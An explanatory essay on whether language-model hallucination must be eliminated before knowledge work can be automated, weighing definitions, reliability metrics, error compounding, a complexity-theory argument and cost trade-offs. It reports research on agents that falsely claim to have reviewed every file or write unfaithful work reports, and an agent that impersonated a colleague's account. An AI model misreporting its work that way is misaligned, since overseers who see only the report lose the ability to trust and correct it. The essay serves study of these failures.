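# Does hallucination in language models have to be solved before knowledge work can be automated?

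## What hallucination, reliability and automation mean

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn patterns from large amounts of text and produce new text in reply to a request. When given tools to open files, search or run code, they can also work through longer jobs as *agents*. Law firms and software companies already use them for knowledge work. Many people argue that such work cannot be automated until hallucination stops. Others think hallucination only has to become rare, or that it is one fault among several. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what the terms mean.

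### One memo, four errors

When one company buys another, junior lawyers read the target's contracts for change-of-control provisions, clauses that take effect when a company gets a new owner. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a test of AI agents on this job, made by Harvey, a firm that sells AI tools to lawyers. The agent gets a folder of documents for the fictional $458 million purchase of Crestview Software Solutions, including eight important contracts. A short instruction from a partner asks it to find the provisions, assess the risk and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. One provision makes an exclusive licence from Pinnacle non-exclusive once Crestview changes hands.

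A draft memo could go wrong here in at least four ways. It could cite a clause that lets Pinnacle terminate on sixty days' notice when the contract has none. It could cite the real clause but misstate it, so that the board believes the licence will end. It could leave out the Pinnacle licence. Or it could end by stating that the agent reviewed all eight contracts when the agent left one unopened.

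Which of these count as hallucinations depends on who is using the word. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of legal research tools, found that vendors used it in several senses. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use it only for cases, statutes and regulations that do not exist. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but this was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues call a response hallucinated if it contains a false statement or wrongly asserts that a source supports a statement. They code refusals and uncited answers as incomplete, and they count a partial answer as correct if what it contains is true.

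Some definitions are broader, such as the one in the research survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), which includes output that drifts from the user's instructions. The partner asked for the change-of-control provisions, so under that definition a memo that left out the Pinnacle licence might count as a hallucination.

| Error in the memo | Narrow: invented sources only | Middle: false or wrongly sourced statements | Broad: also departures from instructions |
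|---|---|---|---|
| Invented clause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misread clause | No | Yes | Yes |
| Omitted clause | No | No | Arguably |
| False report that a file was checked | No | Yes, if statements about the work count | Yes |

The middle definition is the most useful for the question of automation. The narrow one does not cover a memo that misleads the board about a real contract. The broad one makes hallucination nearly a synonym for bad work, so it becomes trivially true that hallucination must be eliminated before machines can do the work well. Under the middle definition, an omission is a different fault, though it can do as much damage. Grupen and colleagues treat a report that finds eight of ten risks as materially incomplete, since a missing risk might change the price of the deal. An omission may also be harder to catch, because there is no suspicious clause for a lawyer to look up.

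### False about the world, or unfaithful to the source

Machine translation researchers first used the word "hallucination" for translations that were disconnected from the source sentence. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how its meaning later changed in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. Summarisation researchers applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. As people began asking models questions without supplying a document, it came to cover false statements about the world. With agents, it was extended to actions, such as trying to click a button that is not on the page. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting categories as overlapping and still unsettled.

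Liu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an example. A model receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

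Their remedy is to make every test name its yardstick. The tester fixes a reference world $W$, which settles what is true; a view $V$, the part of that world the model can see; and a conflict policy $P$, which decides what wins when sources disagree. The tester then breaks the answer $y$ to a request $x$ into its separate claims $C(y)$ and marks each claim true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if and only if

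$$\exists\, c \in C(y) : T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

For the Crestview memo, the reference world is mainly the folder of contracts, and the agent can see all of it. The policy matters when a contract is wrong about the law. Suppose one cites a repealed statute. Under a strict rule that the documents always take precedence, a memo that corrects the citation would count as unfaithful, even though repeating it as good law would be false. Most partners would want the correction, with a note explaining it.

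The formula leaves out claims marked unknown, and other researchers are stricter about these. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) counts a coding agent's claim about its own work as unfaithful if it goes beyond what the agent's records establish, even when nobody has shown the claim to be false. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) goes further and separates hallucination from factuality. It judges hallucination by whether a response matches the evidence the model was supposed to use, whereas judging factuality requires an outside authority. There are good reasons to prefer the stricter view for professional work. Magesh and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case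 about police questioning. A lawyer who copied that citation into a brief would be in trouble even though the conclusion is right.

A model's answer is *closed-book* when the model has only what it learned in training, and *grounded* when it works from documents that someone supplied or that it looked up. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) test closed-book answering in *AA-Omniscience*, a set of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and business. They give the model no documents or search and instruct it to answer only if confident. They count *abstentions*, replies such as "I don't know", separately from wrong answers, and define the *hallucination rate* as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Contract review is grounded work, as is much of what professionals do, so a closed-book score is poor evidence of how often a contract memo will contain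 invented information.

Giving a model documents to draw on does not eliminate hallucination. Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool returned a real case with a real citation, but another judge had decided it.

### Ordinary error and deception

Not every mistake in a memo is a hallucination. An agent may read the Pinnacle clause correctly and then rate a serious risk as minor, or recommend asking for a waiver after closing when the deal team needs it before closing. Liu and colleagues call these planning errors, because the agent understands the situation correctly but makes a poor decision. They also exclude incentive errors, where training or prompting has pushed an uncertain model towards a confident answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), however, treats the confident guess as the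 typical hallucination. A client who reads an invented clause cannot tell which process produced it, so it is more practical to judge the statement regardless of its cause.

Deception adds the aim of making someone believe something false. The false report that a file was checked looks most like deception, but researchers disagree about how to classify it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, call it *overclaiming* and distinguish it from both hallucination and deception. They define hallucination as a mismatch with the input or with knowledge of the world, whereas an overclaim contradicts the agent's own record of its actions. Researchers who study strategic deception give a model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide, and the agents in this paper had neither.

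Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files and compared each final report with the log of files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of the reports from those incomplete reviews, 52.8% contained an explicit claim of full coverage, and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. The researchers built demanding sets of files because simpler ones had not reliably produced this behaviour, so the rates do not carry over to agent work in general. Under the middle definition, the explicit claims are hallucinations, while the unmentioned gaps are omissions because the report contains no false sentence about them.

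One good reason to count false work reports as hallucinations, whatever their cause, is that the person who delegates a job often sees only the report. Yang and colleagues describe a developer whose database lacked some tables. The agent added code and reported that the tables would now exist. The same errors came back after a restart because the new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. Of 435 reports the researchers sampled from real coding sessions, 37.24% contained at least one unfaithful claim. However, an agent can also report honestly on unfinished work or make false claims about work that succeeded.

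### Reliability and repeated success

A tool that never invents anything can still be unfit for unsupervised use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and similar fields and divides it into four parts. *Consistency* means that repeated runs on the same folder give the same result. *Robustness* means that a rephrased instruction or a failed file download does not ruin the work. *Predictability* means that the agent's stated confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. It includes *calibration*, the agreement between confidence and results. For example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. *Safety*, in the paper's narrow sense, means that failures have limited consequences. An agent that e-mails a draft to the other side can do far more harm than one that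 formats a table badly.

All of this differs from a high average score. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which an agent solves task $t$, Rabanser and colleagues score its outcome consistency on that task as $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$. An agent gets 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds in half its runs, and only 0.64 if it succeeds in nine runs out of ten.

Three other measures appear throughout research on agents. *Pass@1* is the average success rate on a single attempt. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which suits work where a cheap test can pick out the good attempt. *τ-bench* (2024), a test built around tasks like customer service, introduced *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If an agent solves a task 90% of the time and attempts are independent, then over five attempts

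$$\text{pass@5} = 1 - 0.1^5 = 99.999\%, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum 5} = 0.9^5 \approx 59\%.$$

In practice nobody knows the true success rate, so testers estimate pass^k from *n* runs with *c* successes, using $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With nine successes in ten runs, 126 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain no failure, so the estimate for pass^5 is 50%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds the condition that earlier attempts must not change the outside world for later ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that published pass@1 figures too often rest on a single run.

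An agent that averages 90% over many tasks has a pass^5 of 59% if the tasks are equally hard and its attempts are independent, but 90% if it always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. Real results lie somewhere between. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, gave one model three attempts at each of 48 tasks in one group. The model's pass@3 was 0.542 and its pass^3 was 0.312, which means it solved 15 tasks every time, 11 sometimes and 22 never. If the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, a pass^3 of 0.312 would have implied a pass@3 of about 0.97. Failures cluster in particular tasks, and a firm that knows which ones can send them to people.

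Another measure, the *all-pass rate*, is the share of tasks in which the work meets every criterion in its marking scheme. Harvey's scheme for the Crestview memo has 57 criteria. If an agent had a 99% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its memo would meet all 57 about 56% of the time.

### Assistance, automation and substitution

In *assistance*, a person uses the output and approves it before it takes effect. Harvey describes lawyers delegating work and then reviewing it, which is assistance even if the agent writes every word of the memo. In *automation*, the output takes effect without a person's approval. For example, the memo goes to the board, or the consent request goes to Pinnacle, without a lawyer reading it. *Substitution* means that fewer people are employed to do the same amount of work.

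Substitution and automation can each happen without the other. A firm whose lawyers review agents' memos faster than they used to write them may hire fewer junior lawyers, which is substitution without automation. Another firm may automate its routine reviews and take on more clients with the same staff. The savings from using agents depend largely on *verification cost*, the time and money it takes to find out whether an output is correct. If a lawyer has to reread all eight contracts to trust the memo, assistance saves little.

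The claim that hallucination is an obstacle to automation also has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that no work can be automated until hallucination is eliminated. The weak form is that nobody should leave a system unsupervised where errors have serious consequences. Someone can accept the weak form for the Crestview memo and still let an agent sort the firm's incoming mail.

### Three readings of "prerequisite"

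The claim that hallucination must be solved before knowledge work can be automated may mean that it must be *eliminated*. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. But if a model writes "I don't know" about the Pinnacle licence in a memo, the memo contains no hallucination and still doesn't do the job, so eliminating hallucination would not be enough.

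It may also mean that hallucination must fall below some rate. Setting that rate requires defining what counts as a hallucination and weighing how serious each kind is. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the benchmarking firm's version of Harvey's test, built with Harvey, separates material hallucinations, which would mislead a reader on a point of substance, from minor ones. It gives no credit for a task whose output contains a material one. The tolerable rate is surely higher for a wrong page reference than for an invented right to terminate a contract.

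Or it may mean that hallucination must be *detectable*, by the model's own stated doubt or by an outside check, before anyone acts on it. Rabanser and colleagues lean this way when they prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. Yang and colleagues built a checker that compares an agent's report with the log of its work. On 419 real reports, it scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A model simply asked to find unfaithful claims scored about 13 points lower.

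The answer may depend on whether solving hallucination means eliminating it, keeping it below some threshold, or making it detectable. An agent that invents one clause in a thousand memos, with no outward sign, would meet many thresholds, but it still hallucinates and a reader can't tell where. One that errs in every tenth memo but always marks the doubtful passage also still hallucinates, and probably too often to meet the threshold, yet a lawyer could accept the unmarked passages without reading them.

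## The case that hallucination must be solved first

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, wrote in *AI agents hype versus reality redux* (2025) that "you can't build reliable agents unless you can solve the hallucination problem". He expected agents to do a huge share of human knowledge work eventually, but probably not this decade except in narrow uses. He thought solving hallucination would not be enough, because agents would also need common sense and sound reasoning.

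Later that year, *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, called hallucinations "the final hurdle" before generative AI becomes a worthwhile technology. The article treats hallucination as a bounded engineering problem that better training and testing could reduce. Marcus, by contrast, doubts that language models alone will ever be a sound basis for agents, because he thinks they mimic the words people use in doing a task without understanding the task.

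### The argument in five premises

The strongest form of this argument draws on Marcus and the technology analyst Benedict Evans, because no single writer sets out the whole of it. In *The Deep Research problem*, Evans checked a sample report from Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds.

1. Professional work needs correct answers. A client may rely on any figure in a table, so for Evans, if there are mistakes in it, "it doesn't matter how many there are".
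2. Models err unpredictably. Some prompts work and others give strange results, and Marcus warned that it would be "difficult to know in advance what to expect".
3. Their errors look like good work. In a magazine article for *Fortune*, Marcus (2026), in *9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)*, wrote of "silly mistakes, some of which are hard to detect".
4. A person therefore has to check everything, because nothing marks out the parts that are wrong.
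5. Checking everything takes about as long as doing the work. If Evans has to check every number in a table, "then it hasn't saved me any time".

If all five are true, handing work to a model saves no labour until the errors stop.

The sample report that Evans checked put Japan's smartphone market at 69% iPhone and 31% Android, citing two sources. One had not shown 69% for over a year. The other led back, after some digging, to a research firm whose figures were nearly the reverse, 63% Android and 36% iPhone. A Japanese regulator's survey put Android at about 53%. Nothing in the table made the Japanese row look different from the others, and Evans found the error only because he knew the subject and looked.

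Other writers support the middle premises. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes systems that surpass people on advanced mathematics yet sometimes fail at elementary-school problems, or that answer a question perfectly in one wording and struggle with it in another. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) warned that headings, citations and confident arguments can make a Deep Research report look like the work of a PhD-level assistant. Sloppy writing often gives a manager some warning that a junior employee's research is sloppy, but a model's prose gives much less warning.

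Neither Marcus nor Evans believes anything as strong as the fifth premise. Evans says the tool could cut the work on a 20-page report from a couple of days to a couple of hours if he knew the subject well, and he could fix the mistakes himself. Marcus grants in *Fortune* that AI can make some workers more productive. Both describe assistance that saves labour while the model still hallucinates. So the premise holds at most for work in which checking an answer means redoing it, such as tracing every number in a table to its source. How much work is like that depends on how much effort checking takes.

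The first premise is also open to doubt. Evans argues that going from 85% to 91% correct would not help him, but reaching 100% would change the nature of the product. He is right if a single unmarked error makes the whole table unusable, but analysts' tables have always contained some errors, and clients still buy them.

The *Fortune* article never uses the word "hallucination", and its argument also depends on other weaknesses. Marcus calls current AI "jagged", meaning good at some things and poor at others, and points out that doing some of the tasks in a job is different from doing the job. He adds that much office work involves reading charts, diagrams or blueprints, which models still had trouble with. He also cites the Remote Labor Index, a test built from jobs that people can do entirely over the internet. Agents had adequately completed fewer than 4.5% of those jobs. If he is right,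 a model that never hallucinated would still replace few people.

### How errors accumulate

Agents seem to make the problem worse, because a long job gives them many chances to go wrong. *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025) cites a test by the company Penrose in which models tracked account balances through a year of real data, and their errors compounded.

The usual way to put numbers on this is to suppose that a job has $N$ steps and that the agent gets each one right with probability $p$. Then

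$$\Pr(\text{all } N \text{ steps right}) = p^N.$$

At 99% per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For a 90% chance of finishing, the agent needs $p = 0.9^{1/100}$, which is about 99.9% per step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the longest job an agent can finish with a chosen probability $s$:

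$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Success per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Longest job at 50% | Longest job at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps | about 10 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 690 steps | about 105 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,900 steps | about 1,050 steps |

Sinha and colleagues see grounds for optimism in this arithmetic, which people usually cite as a reason for pessimism. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single questions, but it makes the longest feasible job ten times longer.

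The formula also supports the strong claim less than it first seems to. For a job of any fixed length, some per-step success rate below 100% is good enough, so the arithmetic is a reason to make errors rare. Concluding that errors must be eliminated requires the further assumption that models will never reach the necessary rate. Because $p$ covers every kind of error, an agent that had stopped hallucinating but still misjudged one step in a hundred would finish the 100-step job no more often than one that hallucinated at that rate.

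### Independent errors

The calculation assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a simple task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

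The researchers then edited the record of the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true of larger models too, but not of models that reason in writing before they answer. In 2025 the best of these, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. So the formula overestimated how well older models would do on long jobs, and reasoning removed at least this cause of declining accuracy.

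In professional work, errors also depend on each other through the agent's notes and drafts. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small early mistake, such as a missing filter or a wrong ID, persists because later steps reuse the result as if it were correct. The output can then be internally consistent and still wrong. Suppose the agent reviewing the Crestview contracts wrongly notes early on that Pinnacle may terminate its licence. It may then rate the risk, estimate the lost revenue and draft a recommendation, all reasoned correctly from that note. This counts as one error in the formula, but it spoils the memo, and it is harder for a lawyer to spot because the rest of the memo agrees with it.

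For realistic tasks, nobody has yet established whether the risk of failure rises or falls as the task goes on. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a person. On that model, an agent's *half-life* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about a third that long. The paper's author, Ord, has since come to think that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Zhao, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026).

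Zhao shows that the data used to support both views cannot show which is right. The evaluation group METR plots agents' success against the time people need for each task. If tasks differ in difficulty and each has its own constant risk of failure, easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes as tasks get longer, so the risk appears to fall even though it falls on no single task. Repeated attempts at the same task are more informative. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Using such repeats, and assumptions that the data cannot verify, Zhao estimates that the risk does not steadily fall for five frontier models in one METR release. In another release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

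### Recovery and inessential steps

The second assumption, that a single error ruins the job, is least accurate when an agent can test its own work. A coding agent that breaks something may see a test fail, read the error message and try again. If it gets 1% of steps wrong but catches and repairs nine in ten of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%. Its chance of completing a 100-step job then rises from 37% to 90%, even though its first attempts are no more accurate.

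*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models an agent's work as clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond saving. If clean work has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated at each step, and contaminated work has a 5% chance of failing for good, about 10% of runs avoid failure over 100 steps without any repair. If the agent also has a 25% chance of repairing contaminated work at each step, about 60% do. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how much depends on whether agents notice and undo their mistakes.

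The same paper also examined 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it.

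This evidence helps explain how recovery fails, but it is a poor guide to how often, because the sample included only failed runs and so excluded any that an agent rescued. A language model also annotated the runs, without a check of its agreement with human annotators. Other figures in the paper suggest that recovery is common but incomplete. With an early coding agent, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that researchers have put far more effort into adding agents and structure than into making one agent correct itself, which it considers the harder unsolved problem.

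Outside structure can be very effective when the steps are simple. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got each move right 99.9% of the time would have almost no chance of completing it. The system, called MAKER, generated several answers for each move and chose among them by vote, and it finished without an error. Voting helps because, if three attempts are each right 99% of the time and err independently, at least two are wrong only about 0.03% of the time.

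Every move in the puzzle has one correct answer, and the state of the disks is always known. Legal work has fewer steps like that. If a model misreads the Pinnacle clause the same way each time, the misreading will win the vote.

The third assumption, that every step is essential, is rarely true of office work. If an agent opens the eight contracts in an odd order or repeats a search, the memo is no worse. The number of steps also isn't fixed in advance, since an agent that keeps failing can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty. But some steps matter far more than the average. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and then waited for 81 turns. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected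 message changed anything outside the agent, and together they made the job fail. The number of consequential steps, each weighted by the chance that an error there goes unnoticed, would be a better guide than the raw step count.

Marcus has partly accepted that a system built around a language model can do better than the model alone. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he praises the coding agent Claude Code and credits its success to conventional rule-based software at its core, a combination he has advocated for decades. He adds that it "ain't perfect, or even close". His position has hardened in other ways. After reports of incidents caused by agents, Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, wrote that current agents "simply cannot be trusted". A month later, Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, allowed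 that reliability might be improving, but perhaps too slowly to justify the trillions invested. This claim about returns is weaker than the claim that nobody can build reliable agents.

### Sikka's argument from computational complexity

In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Varin Sikka of Stanford University and Vishal Sikka of Vianai Systems offer what they present as a proof based on computational complexity, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. WIRED brought the argument to a wider audience in January 2026.

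A language model reads its input as $N$ *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a list of $d$ numbers. In one pass through the network, it performs roughly $N^2 \cdot d$ operations and produces the next token. This work depends on the length of the input, not on how hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka measured one small model that always ran about 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or posed an algebra problem.

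Sikka and Sikka argue that some tasks need more computation than a language model can do. They conclude that if a prompt of length $N$ contains a task whose computation grows at least as fast as $n^3$, where $n < N$, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". Their proof cites a 1965 theorem by Hartmanis and Stearns that, given more time, a computer can solve some problems it could not solve otherwise. They add that a second model has the same limit, so it cannot in general check the first one's answer.

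The central idea is correct for a single pass, because a fixed amount of computation cannot do a job that needs more. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves a narrower result, that one layer of a transformer, the type of network used in language models, cannot reliably combine two look-ups, such as those needed to find a person's grandparent in a large enough family tree.

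Sikka and Sikka claim much more in their theorem, which has several problems. A model that fails at a task need not hallucinate, because it could reply that the calculation is too large for it. The paper avoids this difficulty only by using "hallucination" so broadly that even a correct answer counts as one if the model did not carry out the task properly. Work that grows with the cube of $n$ also does not always exceed the limit. One of the paper's examples is multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices, which takes about $n^3$ steps by the simplest method. But the matrices alone fill at least $2n^2$ tokens of the prompt, so a single pass performs at least $4n^4 \cdot d$ operations, more than the task requires.

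A larger problem for the argument is that models produce many tokens. On the programming forum Lobsters, a commenter called hwayne compared the paper's argument to saying that a processor cannot sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle. The processor can sort the list over enough cycles, and a model that writes out intermediate results can likewise spread a calculation over many passes. Sikka and Sikka anticipate this reply and answer that a single reasoning step may be too complex, and that models' token allowances are far too small for many tasks. The first answer fails whenever the model can break the step into smaller ones. The second is a fair practical point, but it depends on how many tokens a company is willing to pay for, and the theorem does not establish it.

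Sikka and Sikka support the second answer with an Apple study in which reasoning models failed on harder versions of the Towers of Hanoi. MAKER later completed the 20-disk version by dividing the work among more than a million model calls. This does not contradict Sikka and Sikka, who accept that several models together can do more than one, but it means their limit on a single model is weak evidence about systems built from many calls.

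Tools offer a simpler way around the limits. Another of the paper's cubic tasks is finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The model only has to write a short program for this, and an ordinary computer then does the cubic work. Sikka and Sikka themselves mention composite systems and rigorous outside methods as ways to mitigate the limits.

Sikka and Sikka's claim about checking also needs qualifying. As hwayne pointed out, a problem can be very hard to solve and easy to check. A completed sudoku, for example, is easy to check. Sikka and Sikka's main example, confirming that a salesman's route through 20 cities is the shortest possible, is harder. They say a checker without shortcuts must compare the route with about $10^{17}$ others. They are right that proving a route is the shortest is much harder than measuring its length. However, a laptop can settle the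 20-city case in seconds with a standard exact method that takes a few hundred million operations.

An external proof checker, a program that verifies every line of a formal proof, also avoids the limit because it can run for as long as the proof requires. But it confirms only the formal statement it receives, so someone still has to check that this statement matches what the client wanted to know. For most professional documents, nobody has written such a statement.

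Even a flawless version of the theorem would explain little about the Crestview memo, because finding a change-of-control clause in eight contracts takes far less computation than the theorem concerns. A model that invents a clause there does so for some other reason. A more plausible explanation is OpenAI's statistical theory, according to which training would produce some errors even if the data contained none.

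### Which premises could be tested

Most of the argument is empirical. Whether professional work needs correct answers depends partly on what clients, courts and regulators will accept, but researchers could measure how many errors firms already tolerate from their staff. If a signed-off contract memo typically contains a few errors, then professional work does not have to be perfect to be accepted.

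A firm could test whether models err unpredictably by running the same kinds of task many times and checking whether past failures or the model's stated confidence predict where the next error will occur. METR's repeated attempts suggest that success on a particular task is more predictable than the premise of unpredictable errors implies, though they don't show which sentence of a memo is wrong.

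Researchers could plant known errors in otherwise sound memos and count how many a reviewer finds, with and without the model's polished prose. They could also compare how long two groups of lawyers take to reach the same accuracy, one by checking an agent's memo and the other by writing from scratch. If the checkers finish much sooner, the fifth premise is false for that work, and the argument fails there even if the other four premises are true.

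Testing the accumulation argument requires measuring how often an agent's errors are consequential and how often it repairs them, using successful runs as well as failed ones. Experiments could also show how many professional tasks are still too large for an agent with a generous token allowance and a computer to run its programs on, although they cannot overturn a correct theorem about a single pass.

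## The case that hallucination only has to be rare enough to pay

Employers already pay for work that contains mistakes. A law firm knows that its junior lawyers will misread some clauses, and it hires them anyway because their work is worth more than the mistakes cost. On this view, a firm should judge a language model the same way. If the saving in wages exceeds the extra cost of errors, the firm gains by using the model, even if the model never stops hallucinating. That extra cost depends on what a mistake costs and how often people already make one.

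### People and AI on the same task

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in May 2025 that models probably hallucinate less often than people, but in more surprising ways. He added that "it really depends how you measure it" and that hallucination was not necessarily a barrier to human-level AI, according to *AI might be hallucinating less than humans do* (Gülen, 2025). He was speculating in reply to a journalist's question.

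A direct test of Amodei's claim would give people and models the same work and count the false statements each presented as fact. The closest studies count all wrong answers, so they test his claim less well. But they are a better test of the cost argument, because a client who acts on a wrong answer loses as much whether the adviser invented a fact or reasoned badly from true ones.

Some of the most favourable results for AI come from medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of experts working through a case. The system had to ask about the patient's history, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results came in, rather than start with a full summary. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases. Physicians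 reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Its work-ups also cost less than the physicians', according to Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026).

The complex cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and were highly unusual. The physicians were generalists working alone, though in practice many would have called a specialist. A 64% error rate on such cases is therefore a poor estimate of how often doctors misdiagnose their own patients. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and there the gap is smaller but still wide. All the cases were simulated, so the study could not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans to compare the system with physicians on real patients at a Boston hospital.

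In another study, an OpenAI model given the medical profiles and histories of emergency patients was right or close to right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Accuracy also depends on how much of the work the AI has to do. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, tested 21 language models on clinical scenarios. When given all the relevant information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but all of them did poorly at the earlier step of listing possible illnesses. The study's corresponding author, Marc Succi, concluded that off-the-shelf models were not ready for unsupervised clinical use. MAI-DxO did well on cases where it had to gather the evidence itself, which suggests that the structure around a model can partly make up for this weakness.

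Evidence on office work is older and harder to turn into an error rate. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from 44 occupations compared unlabelled work by models and by experienced people in the same field. On 220 tasks, the graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's 47.6% of the time. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated, but when graders preferred the human's work, it was usually because the model had not fully followed its instructions. These comparisons don't show how many errors either side made. The graders also agreed only 71% of the time, so a firm's estimate of any error rate will depend on who grades the work.

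These studies support a narrower claim than Amodei's. On some diagnostic tasks, AI now makes fewer errors than physicians working alone, but none of the studies shows whether it invents fewer facts. His remark about surprising errors may matter more than the one about their number, because how surprising an error is affects how much harm it does.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose a firm pays a person $w$ to do a task and could pay $c$ to have an AI do it. The person gets it wrong with probability $h$ and the AI with probability $e$. Each error that reaches the client costs $L$ on average. Including the losses, the person costs $w + hL$ per task and the AI, with nobody reviewing its work, costs $c + eL$. The AI is cheaper when

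$$c + eL < w + hL \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e < h + \frac{w-c}{L}.$$

The second term is the increase in error rate that the wage savings can cover. Suppose a task costs $200 in wages or $10 with an AI, and people get it wrong 3% of the time. If an error costs $2,000, the AI breaks even at an error rate of 12.5%, more than four times the human rate, because both options then cost an average of $260 per task, including errors. If an error costs $100,000, the break-even rate is about 3.2%, because the $190 saved covers an increase of only 0.19 percentage points.

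As long as the AI is cheaper than the person and its errors cost no more than human ones, the limit never falls below $h$. The AI therefore never has to be more accurate than a person, however expensive errors become. Under this formula, hallucination has to be eliminated first only if people do the task perfectly.

The same inequality shows how long an error must take to fix before a less accurate AI stops saving time overall. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), the independent researcher Solomon Shalom Lijo calls this figure the *break-even defect cost* and measures it in minutes of work. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if an error takes less than $18/0.03 = 600$ minutes to fix. A manager may find it easier to judge whether an error takes more than ten hours to fix than to estimate its cost in money.

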